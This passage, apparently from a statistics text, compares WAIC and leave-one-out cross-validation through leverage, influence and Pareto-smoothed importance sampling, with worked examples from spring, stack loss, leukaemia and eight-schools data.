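Leverage describes how an observation's outcome would affect the fit, and it doesn't depend on the value of that outcome. Influence describes how much the observation actually affected the fit. Plummer (2026), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, shows that the WAIC penalty is a sum of influences.

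In this argument, each observation has a weight w, the power to which its likelihood is raised in the posterior. A weight of 1 is ordinary inference, 0 deletes the observation and 2 counts it twice. When w is close to 1, the distance between the original and reweighted posteriors is proportional to (w − 1)² times the posterior variance of that observation's log-likelihood. This holds for a family of distances that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log ratio of two densities. Plummer calls the variance the observation's local influence, and the sum of the local influences is the WAIC penalty before division by n.

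Two other measures use large changes of weight. The doubling influence is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the one that counts the observation twice. Its sum is an alternative WAIC penalty, also due to Watanabe. The zeroing influence is twice the divergence when the observation is deleted. (Plummer's definition omits this factor of two, but the closed formula includes it.) In the linear model with known variance:

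- Doubling: r²h/(s²(1 + h)) + h − log(1 + h)
- Local: r²h/s² + h²/2
- Zeroing: r²h/(s²(1 − h)) − h − log(1 − h)

| | Heavy reading | Sixteen light readings together |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Doubling influence | 3.095 | 0.765 |
| Local influence (WAIC penalty) | 4.625 | 0.789 |
| Zeroing influence | 9.193 | 0.814 |

The three measures always follow this order, and they are nearly equal for small h. Plummer points out that local influence is the better approximation to the effect of deletion. This agrees with Gelman and colleagues' finding that the usual WAIC penalty comes closer to cross-validation than the alternative does. Of the three measures, only the deletion measure goes to infinity as h approaches 1, as does Cook's distance, the standard measure of influence in non-Bayesian regression.

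An observation's LOO loss is exactly its training loss plus the average of its doubling and zeroing influences. For the heavy reading, the training loss is 4.122 and the average influence is 6.144, which gives a LOO loss of 10.27. WAIC differs from LOO because it replaces this average with the local influence. That is a good substitute when doubling and deleting an observation have nearly equal effects, but at a leverage of 0.5 the effects differ by a factor of three.

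Plummer connects leverage to DIC in the same way, since one version of the DIC penalty is the sum of the leverages. That sum is 1 for the spring model, while the WAIC penalty is 5.4. Leverage is an expected influence, calculated as if the model's forecasts were true, and Plummer concludes that DIC builds in the assumption that the model is correct. WAIC uses the observed outcomes, so it reacts to a point that fits badly.

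A single observation can account for much of the penalty even in a large data set. Plummer fitted a regression to predict the meat weight of 2,835 adult abalone, a shellfish, from their sex, dimensions and total weight. One animal accounted for nearly half of the total influence, and therefore of the WAIC penalty. Its recorded height was 226 and its length 91, almost certainly a recording error. Another animal, with a height of 3 and a length of 127, also had high leverage and influence. A third had unusually little meat for its size, and it stood out only when Plummer divided influence by leverage.

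### Predicting at the same inputs

In the paper on unknown information sources, Watanabe distinguishes two generalisation losses for regression. The fixed-input loss is the expected loss on new outcomes at the n input values already in the data, averaged over those inputs. The random-input loss is the expected loss on a new pair of input and outcome from the source that produced the data. According to Watanabe, when the inputs are fixed, WAIC can be used to estimate the fixed-input loss but LOO cannot, and the difference becomes large when the data contain a leverage point or the inputs have many dimensions.

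For the spring, the fixed-input loss concerns someone who will repeat the experiment with the same seventeen loads. The algebra is short enough to test the claim. Let the real noise variance be R times the assumed one at every input, and let b be the error of the best linear fit at the input in question, that is, the true mean there minus the line that least squares would give without noise. The expected squared residual is Rs²(1 − h) + b², because the line has partly followed the point. A new outcome at the same input lies at an expected squared distance of Rs²(1 + h) + b² from the fitted value. The expected fixed-input loss at that input, again without the common constant, is therefore

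½ log(1 + h) + R/2 + b²/(2s²(1 + h))

Subtracting this from the expected LOO and WAIC terms leaves their average errors:

- LOO: −½ log(1 − h²) + b²h/(s²(1 − h²))
- WAIC: h²/2 − Rh³/(1 + h) + b²h/s²

Take a correct mean function first, so that b = 0.

| Average error against the fixed-input loss, b = 0 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO, any R | 0.005 | 0.144 | 0.511 |
| WAIC, R = 1 | 0.004 | 0.042 | 0.036 |
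| WAIC, R = 4 | 0.001 | −0.208 | −0.818 |

LOO is too high because it forecasts the stretch at 4 kg only from readings at lighter weights. Someone who repeats the experiment already has one reading at 4 kg, so their forecasting problem is easier. The error does not depend on R, for the same reason that the excess loss did not depend on the true variance in the normal model.

WAIC is much closer than LOO to the predictive loss when the assumed noise variance is right. The training loss is too low by Rh/(1 + h) on average, and the WAIC penalty averages Rh(1 − h) + h²/2, which is nearly the same for small h. When the real noise is much larger than the assumed noise, the penalty is too small. At h = 0.5, WAIC has the smaller average error for R up to about 3.2, and LOO has the smaller error above that. So Watanabe's statement holds when the noise variance is roughly correct or the leverage is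 small, but the reverse is true when the variance is badly underestimated at a high-leverage point.

A wrong mean function makes both estimators inaccurate. Suppose the spring stretches by 10 mm at 1 kg and 46 mm at 4 kg on average, with a noise variance of 1 mm², so that no straight line through the origin is right. Then b = 3 mm at the heavy load. The expected loss on a new reading there is 4.62, but WAIC averages 9.16 and LOO 10.77. The wrong mean adds b²h/s² = 4.5 to WAIC's error and 6 to LOO's.

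This error arises because we cannot tell from a single reading at 4 kg whether the response is curved or the noise term is large. Both estimators apply the correction that suits noise. If the residual is noise, the line has moved towards a value that will not recur, so the training loss is too optimistic and needs a large correction. But if the response is curved, the next reading at 4 kg will again be close to 46 mm, and moving the line towards it improved the prediction there.

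Rosset and Tibshirani give the matching result for squared error. With fixed inputs, the training error of least squares with p coefficients is too low by exactly 2σ²p/n on average, where σ² is the true noise variance, however wrong the mean function is. A criterion that counts parameters therefore does well here if it uses the right noise variance. AIC failed in the last case because the model's variance was wrong. For the spring, only the mean is wrong, so AIC's expected value exactly equals the fixed-input loss of the plug-in forecast. Even the uncorrected training loss T comes closer than WAIC or LOO. Averaged over the seventeen inputs, T is 0.05 too low, while WAIC is 0.28 too high and LOO is 0.38 too high.

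Econometricians know the same excess from the robust, or "sandwich", estimate of the variance of regression coefficients, which uses squared residuals in place of an assumed noise variance. The first part of the WAIC penalty, the sum of r²h/s², measures this robust variance relative to the posterior variance, and is also the estimated trace in Takeuchi's criterion. Gao and Ding (2026), in *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors*, show that with fixed inputs the robust estimate is too large in big samples. The excess is a sum of the squared errors of the mean function, weighted by the inputs, which becomes the sum of b²h/s² on the scale of the WAIC penalty. They credit earlier versions of the point to White (1983), Chow (1984) and Abadie and colleagues (2014).

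### Predicting at new inputs

Gao and Ding also confirm that the robust estimate is consistent when the inputs are random. The extra term then reflects real variation in the fitted line. LOO also works as an estimate of predictive loss when the inputs are treated as random.

Statisticians often condition on random inputs, treating them as fixed. The usual justification, set out in *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018), is that the distribution of the inputs carries no information about the regression parameters. This holds only if the model is correct. When the true response is curved, the best straight line depends on where the inputs lie. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) add in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that random inputs and a curved response together make the fitted slope vary from sample to sample even if the outcomes contain no noise. With the curved spring and perfect measurements,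 the slope fitted to seventeen loads is 10 if none is heavy, 10.75 if one is and 11.02 if two are.

Suppose each load, including the one for the next reading, is drawn independently and is 4 kg with probability 1/17 and 1 kg otherwise. Each pair of load and stretch is then an independent draw, so the expected LOO equals the expected random-input loss after sixteen observations, however wrong the line is. The table compares exact averages for this scheme with those for the fixed design of sixteen light loads and one heavy load. The noise variance is 1 mm² throughout, as the model assumes.

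| Expected loss, 17 observations | Fixed loads, straight response | Fixed loads, curved response | Random loads, straight response | Random loads, curved response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.445 | 1.878 | 1.450 | 1.966 |
| WAIC | 1.448 | 2.163 | 1.449 | 1.924 |
| LOO | 1.454 | 2.257 | 1.452 | 1.965 |

With random loads and a curved response, LOO is 0.001 too low and WAIC is 0.042 too low. WAIC is even below 1.948, the lowest loss this model can attain. The h³ gap between the estimators was mostly error in LOO when the loads were fixed, but here it is error in WAIC. The true loss is higher than with fixed loads mainly because 36% of samples contain no heavy load, and after such a sample the forecast for a future heavy load is off by 6 mm on average.

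LOO is right here only on average over samples, because large errors in opposite directions cancel. In samples without a heavy load, the true loss averages 2.011, while LOO and WAIC both average 1.449, because nothing in the data reveals the curve. In samples with exactly one heavy load, the true loss averages 1.878, WAIC 2.163 and LOO 2.257. WAIC is the better estimate for a sample with exactly one heavy load, whether future loads repeat those in the sample or are drawn at random. WAIC has a lower overall average than LOO because it overestimates the loss by less in these samples and underestimates it by at least as much in the others.

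The choice between predicting at the old inputs and at new ones can matter even without an isolated point, as Watanabe's remark about many dimensions suggests. A regression with 100 observations and 50 coefficients has an average leverage of 0.5. If the inputs are normally distributed and the model is correct, the excess over the best attainable loss is about 0.20 per observation for new outcomes at the old inputs and about 0.35 at new inputs. On average, WAIC estimates the excess as 0.24 and LOO as 0.35. WAIC is therefore a little too high for the old inputs and about 0.10 too low for new inputs, and this shortfall is about 10 on the elpd scale, which sums over the 100 observations.

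Rosset and Tibshirani prove that, for least squares, the expected squared error at new random inputs is never smaller than at the original ones. The result holds for any response curve and assumes only independent pairs and noise that doesn't depend on the inputs. It doesn't extend to every method, since heavily penalised ridge regression can have a smaller error at new inputs. For normally distributed inputs, they show that the variance of the fit increases by σ²(p/n)(p + 1)/(n − p − 1). With p = 50 coefficients and n = 100 observations, the increase is 0.52σ², which roughly doubles the fixed-input variance of 0.5σ².

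Rosset and Tibshirani then simulated this setting 5,000 times for each of six combinations of input distribution and response curve. The variance formula was accurate for normal and uniform inputs. For inputs from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, where extreme values are common, the real increase was much larger than the formula gave. With a curved response, the additional bias at new inputs was larger than the whole bias at the old ones, so a correction based on a straight response did very poorly. They treat LOO as the gold standard because it was the only criterion they tried that needed no assumptions about the inputs or the response.

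A formula that John Tukey proposed in 1967 did slightly better than LOO in essentially all the simulations. It multiplies the sum of squared residuals by (n − 1)/((n − p)(n − p − 1)), which is roughly what LOO becomes if every observation has the average leverage. On the seventeen spring readings, Tukey's formula estimates the mean squared error at 2.27 and LOO at 3.69, while the true value for samples with one heavy load is 2.12. Over all samples from the random scheme, Tukey's formula averages 1.93 and LOO 2.59, against a true average of 2.56.

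## The stack loss data: an outlier, a normal model and the cost of computing leave-one-out

The spring model has a known noise variance, so every LOO term has a closed formula. Most Bayesian models have no such formulas, so software estimates LOO from random draws of the parameters. That estimate has a computational error, separate from the gap between LOO and the true predictive loss. A single surprising observation can make the computational error large.

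The standard example is a set of 21 daily measurements from a plant that oxidises ammonia to nitric acid. The outcome, stack loss, is ten times the percentage of ammonia that escapes. The three inputs are the rate of operation, the temperature of the cooling water and a measure of acid concentration. The model is a linear regression with normal errors and an unknown noise standard deviation σ. On day 21 the stack loss was 15. A least-squares fit to all the data predicts 22.2 for that day, and a fit to the other twenty days predicts 25.1.

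With flat priors on the coefficients and on log σ, this model still has closed formulas, so it is a good test for approximations. At observation 21 the training loss is 4.08 and the exact LOO loss is 6.52, while the LOO losses for the other days are between 2.2 and 4.1. The 21 LOO losses sum to 58.7, with a standard error of 4.4, which is large because there are so few days. Nobody knows the process that generated these data, so the experiments below measure distance from exact LOO and not from the true loss.

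The model, the prior and the data determine exact LOO. Software can approximate it by refitting the model once for each observation, with that observation left out, but this is slow. Vehtari and colleagues fitted a regression to radon measurements from 919 houses in 93 seconds. The 919 refits took more than 20 hours, while estimating LOO from the single fit took less than 5 seconds.

### Leave-one-out from one fit

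Removing yᵢ divides the posterior by p(yᵢ | θ), as in the argument that gave LOO its place in Watanabe's expansion. Draws θ₁, …, θ_S from the full posterior can therefore stand in for draws from the posterior without yᵢ if each has the weight wₛ = 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ). This is importance sampling, and it gives

p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) ≈ Σ wₛ p(yᵢ | θₛ) / Σ wₛ = S / Σ [1/p(yᵢ | θₛ)]

since every product in the first numerator equals 1. The same S draws serve for all n observations.

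The full posterior is already fitted to yᵢ, so parameter values that fit yᵢ badly are rare among its draws. Those values are more plausible when yᵢ is left out, so the few that are drawn have very large weights.

Whether the weights have finite variance depends on the leverage h of the observation left out. Suppose that the noise variance s² is known, as for the spring. If a draw's line lies δ above the fitted value at an observation with residual r, its weight w is proportional to exp((r − δ)²/(2s²)), while the posterior density of δ falls like exp(−δ²/(2s²h)). The average of wᵐ is finite only if the density falls faster than wᵐ grows, which requires m < 1/h. Finite variance is the case m = 2, so it requires h < 1/2. Silva and Zanella (2022) prove in *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models* that this condition is necessary and sufficient for any normal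 prior, with a version of leverage that shrinks as the prior becomes stronger. The heavy reading on the spring has h = 0.5, exactly at the limit, so its weights have infinite variance.

When σ is unknown, a draw can also give yᵢ a tiny density because its σ is small. For a given σ, averaging wᵐ over the position of the line leaves a factor exp(mr²/(2σ²(1 − mh))), which grows without limit as σ goes to 0. The posterior density of σ goes to 0 like exp(−RSS/(2σ²)), where RSS is the sum of squared residuals. With flat priors, the average is finite when

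m × (h + r²/RSS) < 1

Observation 21 has a leverage of 0.285 and accounts for 0.293 of the sum of squared residuals. Because these total 0.577, its weights have finite moments only up to order 1/0.577 = 1.73, which gives them a finite mean but infinite variance. No other observation has a total above 0.45. Peruggia (1997), in *On the variability of case-deletion importance sampling weights*, first derived such conditions for the Bayesian linear model, in terms of leverage and influence, and proved that the variance is infinite for observation 21. The estimate still converges to the right value as S grows, but more slowly than the usual rate of 1/√S.

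### Pareto smoothing and its diagnostic

Above a high threshold, most distributions look like a generalised Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter k measures how heavy the tail is. For positive k, moments exist only up to order 1/k, so the weights of observation 21 have a true k of 0.577. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) uses this fact to tame the largest weights. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, give the current procedure, which the software repeats for each observation:

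1. Compute the raw weights 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ) and sort them.
2. Select the M largest, where M is the smaller of 0.2S and 3√S, rounded down. With 4,000 draws, M is 189.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these M weights. The fit gives a shape k and a scale τ above the cutoff u, the largest weight outside the selection.
4. Replace the z-th smallest of the M weights by u + (τ/k)[(1 − (z − ½)/M)^(−k) − 1], which is approximately its expected value under the fitted distribution.
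5. Cap the new weights at the largest raw weight, and use them in the weighted average of p(yᵢ | θₛ).

The original version in the 2016 paper smoothed the largest 20% of the weights regardless of S, and capped them at S^(3/4) times their average. Both versions give an estimate with finite variance but some bias. An older method truncates the raw weights at √S times their average, and its bias is usually larger.

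The fitted k also serves as the diagnostic. In 2016, Vehtari and colleagues divided its values into three ranges. Below 0.5, the raw weights have finite variance and the estimate converges quickly. Between 0.5 and 1, the weights have a finite mean but infinite variance, and the estimate converges more slowly. Above 1, their mean is infinite too. Vehtari and colleagues recommended a warning above 0.5 but found that the estimate performed well up to 0.7, and they advised using another approach for observations above 0.7.

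The 2024 paper replaced the 0.5 boundary with one that depends on the number of draws. PSIS needs roughly 10^(1/(1 − k)) draws for a reliable estimate, which is 100 draws at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 100,000 at 0.8. Solving for k gives the new threshold:

k < min(1 − 1/log₁₀ S, 0.7)

The limit is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for about 2,200 or more. It stops rising at 0.7 because above that value bias dominates the error however many draws there are. The usual estimate of the Monte Carlo error then becomes misleading, because it measures only variance.

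Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry distribute the method in an R package called loo, and the current version uses this rule. According to the release notes, the package used to label k below 0.5 "good", 0.5 to 0.7 "ok", 0.7 to 1 "bad" and anything higher "very bad". It has dropped the "ok" label, so users with Stan's default of 4,000 draws see no message below 0.7. According to the manual for version 2.10.0, *Efficient Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation and WAIC for Bayesian Models* (Vehtari, Gabry and colleagues, 2026), the package does not report its estimate of the Monte Carlo error if any k is above the threshold. When a user compares models, a separate column now flags each model with any k above the threshold.

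An estimated k can be far above the true one because it depends only on the part of the tail that the draws reach. For the heavy reading on the spring, the true k is 0.5, but the residual of three standard deviations makes the weights rise steeply over the range that 4,000 draws cover, with a slope that corresponds to a k between 1.0 and 1.4. Vehtari and colleagues argue that the estimate is still the right guide because it reflects how the computation behaves at the number of draws the user has. In one of their examples, the weights are bounded, so every moment exists, but importance sampling still fails in high dimensions, as the estimated k indicates.

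### One hundred runs on two data sets

In their 2016 paper, Vehtari and colleagues fitted the stack loss regression 100 times, with 4,000 draws each time, and compared the results with LOO from refits with 100,000 draws. Much of the error came from observation 21, where the estimated k indicated an infinite variance. As they added draws, the estimated k and the LOO term for this observation settled down slowly because k was close to 1. The estimate is again above the theoretical value of 0.577, which would show only with many more draws.

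Replacing the normal errors with Student-t errors reduced both the estimated k and the approximation errors. Under a t distribution, the density of a distant observation falls as a power of the distance, so the weight of a draw that predicts it poorly also grows as a power of the distance. Under the normal model, that weight grows exponentially in the square of the distance.

The same authors also studied a logistic regression that predicts whether leukaemia patients survive more than 50 weeks after diagnosis, from their white blood cell count and a feature of their bone marrow cells. The weights for patient 15 have infinite variance. The estimated k stayed above 1 as the number of draws grew, and the LOO term did not settle. Using the logarithm of the cell count reduced both k and the errors.

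| Root mean square error against exact LOO, summed over observations | PSIS-LOO | PSIS-LOO with refits where k > 0.7 | WAIC | 10-fold | 10-fold, ten splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack loss, normal errors | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 1.34 | 0.46 |
| Stack loss, Student-t errors | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| Leukaemia, cell count | 1.33 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.62 | 0.43 |
| Leukaemia, log cell count | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 1.40 | 0.36 |

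Increasing the number of draws from 4,000 to 16,000 reduced the error of PSIS-LOO on the normal stack loss model from 0.21 to 0.12, about as much as one would expect. On the first leukaemia model, the error fell only from 1.33 to 1.02. Refitting that model once without patient 15 reduced the error to 0.11.

The 2024 paper points out that the ratio of two proper densities always has a finite mean, so the true k is below 1 even when the estimated k is above it. This corrects the 2016 paper, which concluded that the weights of patient 15 have no mean and that the estimate would therefore never converge. The successful refit suggests that the posterior without patient 15 is proper, so in principle the estimate does converge, but it would take an impractical number of draws.

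For the normal model of the stack loss data, the PSIS-LOO error of 0.21 is about a twentieth of the standard error of 4.4, which comes from having only 21 days of data. The computational error matters more when comparing two models, because much of the sampling error cancels but a bias at one observation does not.

### WAIC at the same observation

WAIC needs no weights, and its two terms are usually easy to estimate from the draws. Its error comes from the formula, which agrees with LOO only through third order. Vehtari and colleagues note that WAIC's higher-order terms are those of the training loss, so WAIC is biased towards the training loss when these terms matter. They considered adding correct higher-order terms, but estimating higher moments from draws makes the result noisier, and they found the trade-off between bias and noise harder to control than with PSIS.

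In the closed formulas, the posterior variance of the log-likelihood at observation 21 is 1.92, which raises the training loss of 4.08 to a WAIC term of 6.01, or 0.51 below exact LOO. Over all 21 days WAIC is 0.67 too low. This accounts for nearly all of the error in the simulations, which was 0.68 with 4,000 draws and 0.67 with 16,000. More draws do not help because the error comes from the WAIC formula.

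The limit of 0.4 on these variances lacks the theoretical support that exists for importance weights. Vehtari and colleagues took a model of test results from eight schools, multiplied the data by factors from 0.1 to 4, and found that WAIC began to differ from exact LOO at about the point where one variance passed 0.4. The WAIC function in loo now checks every observation against this limit and prints a warning recommending LOO instead if any variance is higher, as the source code of Stan's *Widely applicable information criterion (WAIC)* shows.

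In the stack loss data two observations exceed the limit, observation 21 by a wide margin. The other, observation 4, has a variance of 0.53, yet WAIC is only 0.03 from exact LOO there. The rule can also miss a real problem. In the linear model with known noise variance, a point with a leverage of 0.8 and no residual has a variance of only 0.32, but WAIC is 0.19 below LOO. A point with a leverage of 0.1 and a residual of three standard deviations has a variance of 0.9, but WAIC and LOO differ by only 0.009. The true values of k are 0.8 and 0.1, so k ranks the two points correctly, although estimates from a few thousand draws would separate them less clearly. The loo documentation page *Diagnostics for Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)* adds that WAIC is also likely to fail when k is above its threshold, and that WAIC lacks an equally accurate diagnostic.

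### What a warning says about the model

A high k means that the posterior would change a lot without the observation, often because the observation is very improbable under a model fitted to the others. According to Stan's glossary, very high values often indicate misspecification, outliers or mistakes in data processing.

The formula for the stack loss regression separates two sources of the k of observation 21. Leverage contributes 0.285, and would do so even if the model were correct. The squared residual contributes 0.293, which is moderate evidence against the model. If the errors were normal, a residual this large would have a probability of about 0.004 on a day chosen in advance, but the chance that at least one of the 21 days shows such a residual could be as high as 0.09.

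The glossary suggests interpreting a high k together with the LOO estimate of the effective number of parameters, which is the summed LOO loss minus the summed training loss.

- If this number is far below the actual number of parameters, the model is probably misspecified, and comparing data simulated from the fitted model with the real data is likely to show how.
- If it is below the actual number but the model has many parameters for the amount of data (more than one for every five observations), the model may simply be too flexible or its prior too weak.
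- If it is above the actual number, the sign of severe misspecification already mentioned, simulated data may still not reveal the problem when there are many parameters for the amount of data.

The stack loss model has 5 parameters and is fitted to 21 observations. Its effective number of parameters is 5.5, so it only just fits the last description.

### What to do about the observation

A reply in the Stan forum thread *Set k_threshold for loo using cmdstanr generated log_lik* says that leaving out the terms with a high k and adding up the rest is worse than keeping the unreliable terms, because the observations with the highest k are the most influential. The reply recommends checking those observations for data errors, since the diagnostic has exposed such errors many times.

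If the data are correct and only a few observations have a high k, we can refit the model without each of them in turn and use the refits to replace only the unreliable terms. For the stack loss regression, this took one extra fit and halved the error.

When there are many such observations, K-fold cross-validation needs fewer fits. It splits the data into K parts, often ten, and predicts each part from a fit to the others. Vehtari and colleagues recommend it when more than K observations have a k above 0.7, because refitting for each of them would take more than K fits. The table shows that K-fold is a poor substitute when only one observation has a high k. On the stack loss data, 10-fold cross-validation was about six times as far from exact LOO as PSIS was, mainly because the result depends on how the days are split. Averaging over ten random splits reduced the error to 0.46 but required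 100 fits.

A third option is to change the model, as with the t errors and the logarithm of the cell count. In the experiments, these changes made LOO easier to compute. They don't necessarily improve prediction, but comparing the LOO estimates of the old and new models can help judge whether they do, once both estimates are reliable.

Refitting can also be inaccurate at outliers. The refit draws parameters from the posterior without yᵢ and averages p(yᵢ | θ) over them. If yᵢ is far from everything else, only rare draws give it a noticeable density, and a finite sample may contain none. Vehtari and Bockting cite an experiment by Paananen and colleagues in which the bias of refitting grew as an outlier moved further away. Vehtari and Bockting's remedy, the CV bridge, uses the fact that p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) is the ratio of the marginal likelihoods of the data with and without yᵢ. It estimates this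 ratio from draws of both posteriors together, in a way that stops a few extreme draws from dominating. It still requires a refit for each observation, so they use it as a reference for judging faster methods.

Moment matching avoids refits by moving the existing draws. It shifts them so that their mean equals the weighted mean for the posterior without yᵢ, then adjusts their variances and covariances if k is still too high. Earlier studies found that the method can lower k without improving the estimate, and Vehtari and Bockting now recommend it as a check, not an estimator.

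Mixture importance sampling, the method of Silva and Zanella, changes the distribution from which the draws come. One additional run of the sampler targets

q(θ) ∝ p(θ | y) × Σⱼ 1/p(yⱼ | θ)

which is a mixture of all n leave-one-out posteriors. The weight of a draw for observation i is its term 1/p(yᵢ | θ) divided by the sum over j. No weight can exceed 1, and the variance of the estimate is finite under very mild conditions. The mixture also concentrates on the difficult observations, since the share of each component is proportional to 1/p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ). For the stack loss model, 69% of the mixture is the posterior without observation 21.

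Silva and Zanella tested the method on gene expression data from 93 bladder cancer patients. With half as many covariates as patients, 24% of the observations had a k above 0.7, and the mean squared error of the estimated log densities was 0.17 for PSIS and 0.0011 for the mixture. With as many covariates as patients, 86% had a high k, and the errors were 3.1 for PSIS and 0.29 for the mixture. These errors were much larger than in simulated data of similar size, which they take as a sign that misspecification makes LOO harder to compute. In a simulation with 100 observations and 100 coefficients, the squared error of the mixture estimate fell almost in proportion to 1/S, where S is the number of draws, while that of PSIS fell like S^(−0.09). At that rate, halving the PSIS error takes about two thousand times as many draws.

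The mixture can be hard to sample when the leave-one-out posteriors lie far apart, because it then has several separate peaks. Vehtari and Bockting found the mixture method accurate in more of their experiments than PSIS, and a version that rebalances the components did better still in most cases. They also supply an error estimate, which the original method lacked. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) instead keeps the draws from the full posterior, estimates the one-dimensional distribution of the weights and integrates over it numerically. In its LOO test, with a single influential observation, the gains were largest for the log predictive density and a score of prediction intervals.

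## Eight schools and overdispersed counts: models with a separate effect for every observation

In the stack loss regression, one day out of 21 strongly influenced the fit. Some models give every observation that much influence because each one has its own parameter. Analysts use such models to combine the results of separate experiments, or when counts vary more than a simple model allows. WAIC and LOO can then differ at every observation, and more data of the same kind does not make them converge. Most of the difference arises because they estimate the loss on different future data.

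### Eight schools

Eight high schools in New Jersey ran a programme to prepare pupils for a college admission test, and a separate randomised experiment in each school measured its effect. The estimated effects yᵢ range from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors σᵢ between 9 and 18. The usual model treats the standard errors as known:

yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, σᵢ²), θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, θᵢ is the true effect in school i, and μ and τ, which have flat priors, are the mean and standard deviation of the true effects across schools. Given μ and τ, the estimate of θᵢ is a weighted average of the school's own result and μ. The weight on the school's own result, τ²/(τ² + σᵢ²), is the observation's leverage. The model pools the schools when τ is small and fits them almost separately when τ is large.

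In the rescaling experiment that produced the 0.4 rule for WAIC, Vehtari and colleagues multiplied the eight effects by factors from 0.1 to 4 and left the standard errors unchanged. Exact LOO, WAIC and PSIS-LOO largely agreed for factors below about 1.5. As the factor increased further, WAIC was the first to underestimate the loss. PSIS-LOO was the best of the approximations, but it also began to fail once the estimated Pareto k exceeded 1.

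A rough estimate of τ shows why the problems start there. The original effects have a standard deviation of 10.4, less than the typical standard error of 12.9, so sampling noise alone could account for all the differences between schools. When the effects are multiplied by 1.5, subtracting the average squared standard error from their variance gives a τ of about 9 and leverages between 0.2 and 0.5. When they are multiplied by 4, τ is about 40 and the leverages are between 0.83 and 0.95. With μ and τ known, the importance weights have infinite variance once the leverage reaches 0.5, as they did for the spring.

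Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*, repeated the calculation at a factor of 4. On the deviance scale (−2 times the log score), exact LOO was 86.0 and WAIC in its usual form was 68.7, a difference of about 1.1 per school in log loss.

The lower figure is easy to reproduce. With no pooling, every residual is zero and each school adds ½ to the WAIC penalty, so the total penalty is 4 and WAIC is 68.2. If someone repeated the eight experiments in the same schools, the expected loss of the unpooled forecasts would also be 68.2, provided that the standard errors are right. WAIC is therefore close to the expected loss for new results from the same schools. LOO instead measures how well the model predicts a new school, because after a school is left out, only the other seven contain any information about its effect. That loss grows without limit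 as τ increases.

### A new measurement or a new unit

A simpler model with the same structure lets us calculate the difference exactly. Each unit i has one measurement yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, 1), and the unit effects follow θᵢ ~ N(0, 4), so their standard deviation is 2. If the analyst knows both distributions, the posterior for θᵢ is normal with mean 0.8yᵢ and variance 0.8, and the leverage is 0.8.

The forecast for a second measurement of the same unit is a normal distribution with mean 0.8yᵢ and variance 1.8. Its average loss is ½ log(2π) + ½ log 1.8 + ½ = 1.71. The training loss averages 1.27 and the WAIC penalty 0.48, so WAIC averages 1.75, slightly above the loss for a second measurement.

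For a new unit, the forecast is normal with mean 0 and variance 5, and its average loss is ½ log(2π) + ½ log 5 + ½ = 2.22. LOO also averages 2.22, because yᵢ is the only measurement that depends on θᵢ, so removing it makes unit i a new unit.

The table shows the same calculation for other spreads between units. The last two rows give the root mean square error of each estimate with eight units, when the target is the loss for a new unit.

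| Standard deviation between units | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Loss for a new measurement on the same unit | 1.510 | 1.622 | 1.713 | 1.740 |
| WAIC, average | 1.523 | 1.663 | 1.748 | 1.761 |
| LOO, average | 1.531 | 1.766 | 2.224 | 2.570 |
| Loss for a new unit | 1.531 | 1.766 | 2.224 | 2.570 |
| Error of WAIC for a new unit | 0.247 | 0.232 | 0.487 | 0.811 |
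| Error of LOO for a new unit | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

At any spread, WAIC is at most 0.05 above the loss for a second measurement of the same unit. It estimates the loss for a new unit slightly better than exact LOO at small spreads and much worse at large ones. WAIC has less variance than LOO because the fit follows each measurement, so extreme measurements affect it less. At a spread of 2, when yᵢ² increases by 1, a unit's LOO loss increases by 0.1 and its WAIC term by only 0.043.

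The two targets differ this much only because each unit has a single measurement. With five measurements per unit and a spread of 2, leaving out one measurement leaves four others on the same unit. LOO and WAIC then both average 1.52, and the loss for a sixth measurement is 1.51. To estimate the loss for a new unit, the analyst has to leave out all five of a unit's measurements together. *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, makes the general point that the validity of LOO, WAIC, AIC and DIC depends on the prediction task.

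### The simulated schools

Vehtari and colleagues also simulated schools, so that they could compare the estimates with a true loss. They drew eight group effects from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and one observation per group with a standard deviation of 10. For each whole number τ from 1 to 30, they used 100 training sets and one test set of 1,000 observations. Because the 100 training sets had different group effects but shared the same test set, the target was in effect the loss for new groups. The four spreads in the table above correspond to τ = 5, 10, 20 and 30.

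At small τ, WAIC had a slightly smaller root mean square error than any other method, including exact LOO. At medium τ, all the approximations had smaller errors than exact LOO. As τ increased further, the approximations' errors kept growing, and WAIC's bias grew faster than PSIS-LOO's. Exact LOO had the largest variance, but its error levelled off. After a standard correction for fitting to seven groups instead of eight, its bias was practically zero at every τ, but its total error changed little.

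The table shows the same pattern even though it assumes that μ and τ are known. The approximations have a smaller error than exact LOO at medium spreads because they are biased towards the training loss, which varies least between samples. Vehtari and colleagues deliberately reproduced this improvement by averaging exact LOO and the training loss with weights of 0.85 and 0.15. The mixture had a smaller error than exact LOO at small and medium τ but more bias at large τ.

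The simulated data came from the same model that Vehtari and colleagues fitted, so the experiment tests what happens with a weak prior on each group effect and only eight observations, not what happens under misspecification. The rescaled real data do not test misspecification either, because the true loss is unknown and exact LOO has to serve as the standard.

### Conditional and marginal likelihoods

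A model with unit effects has two likelihoods. The conditional likelihood treats the unit effects as known, and the marginal likelihood averages over their distribution:

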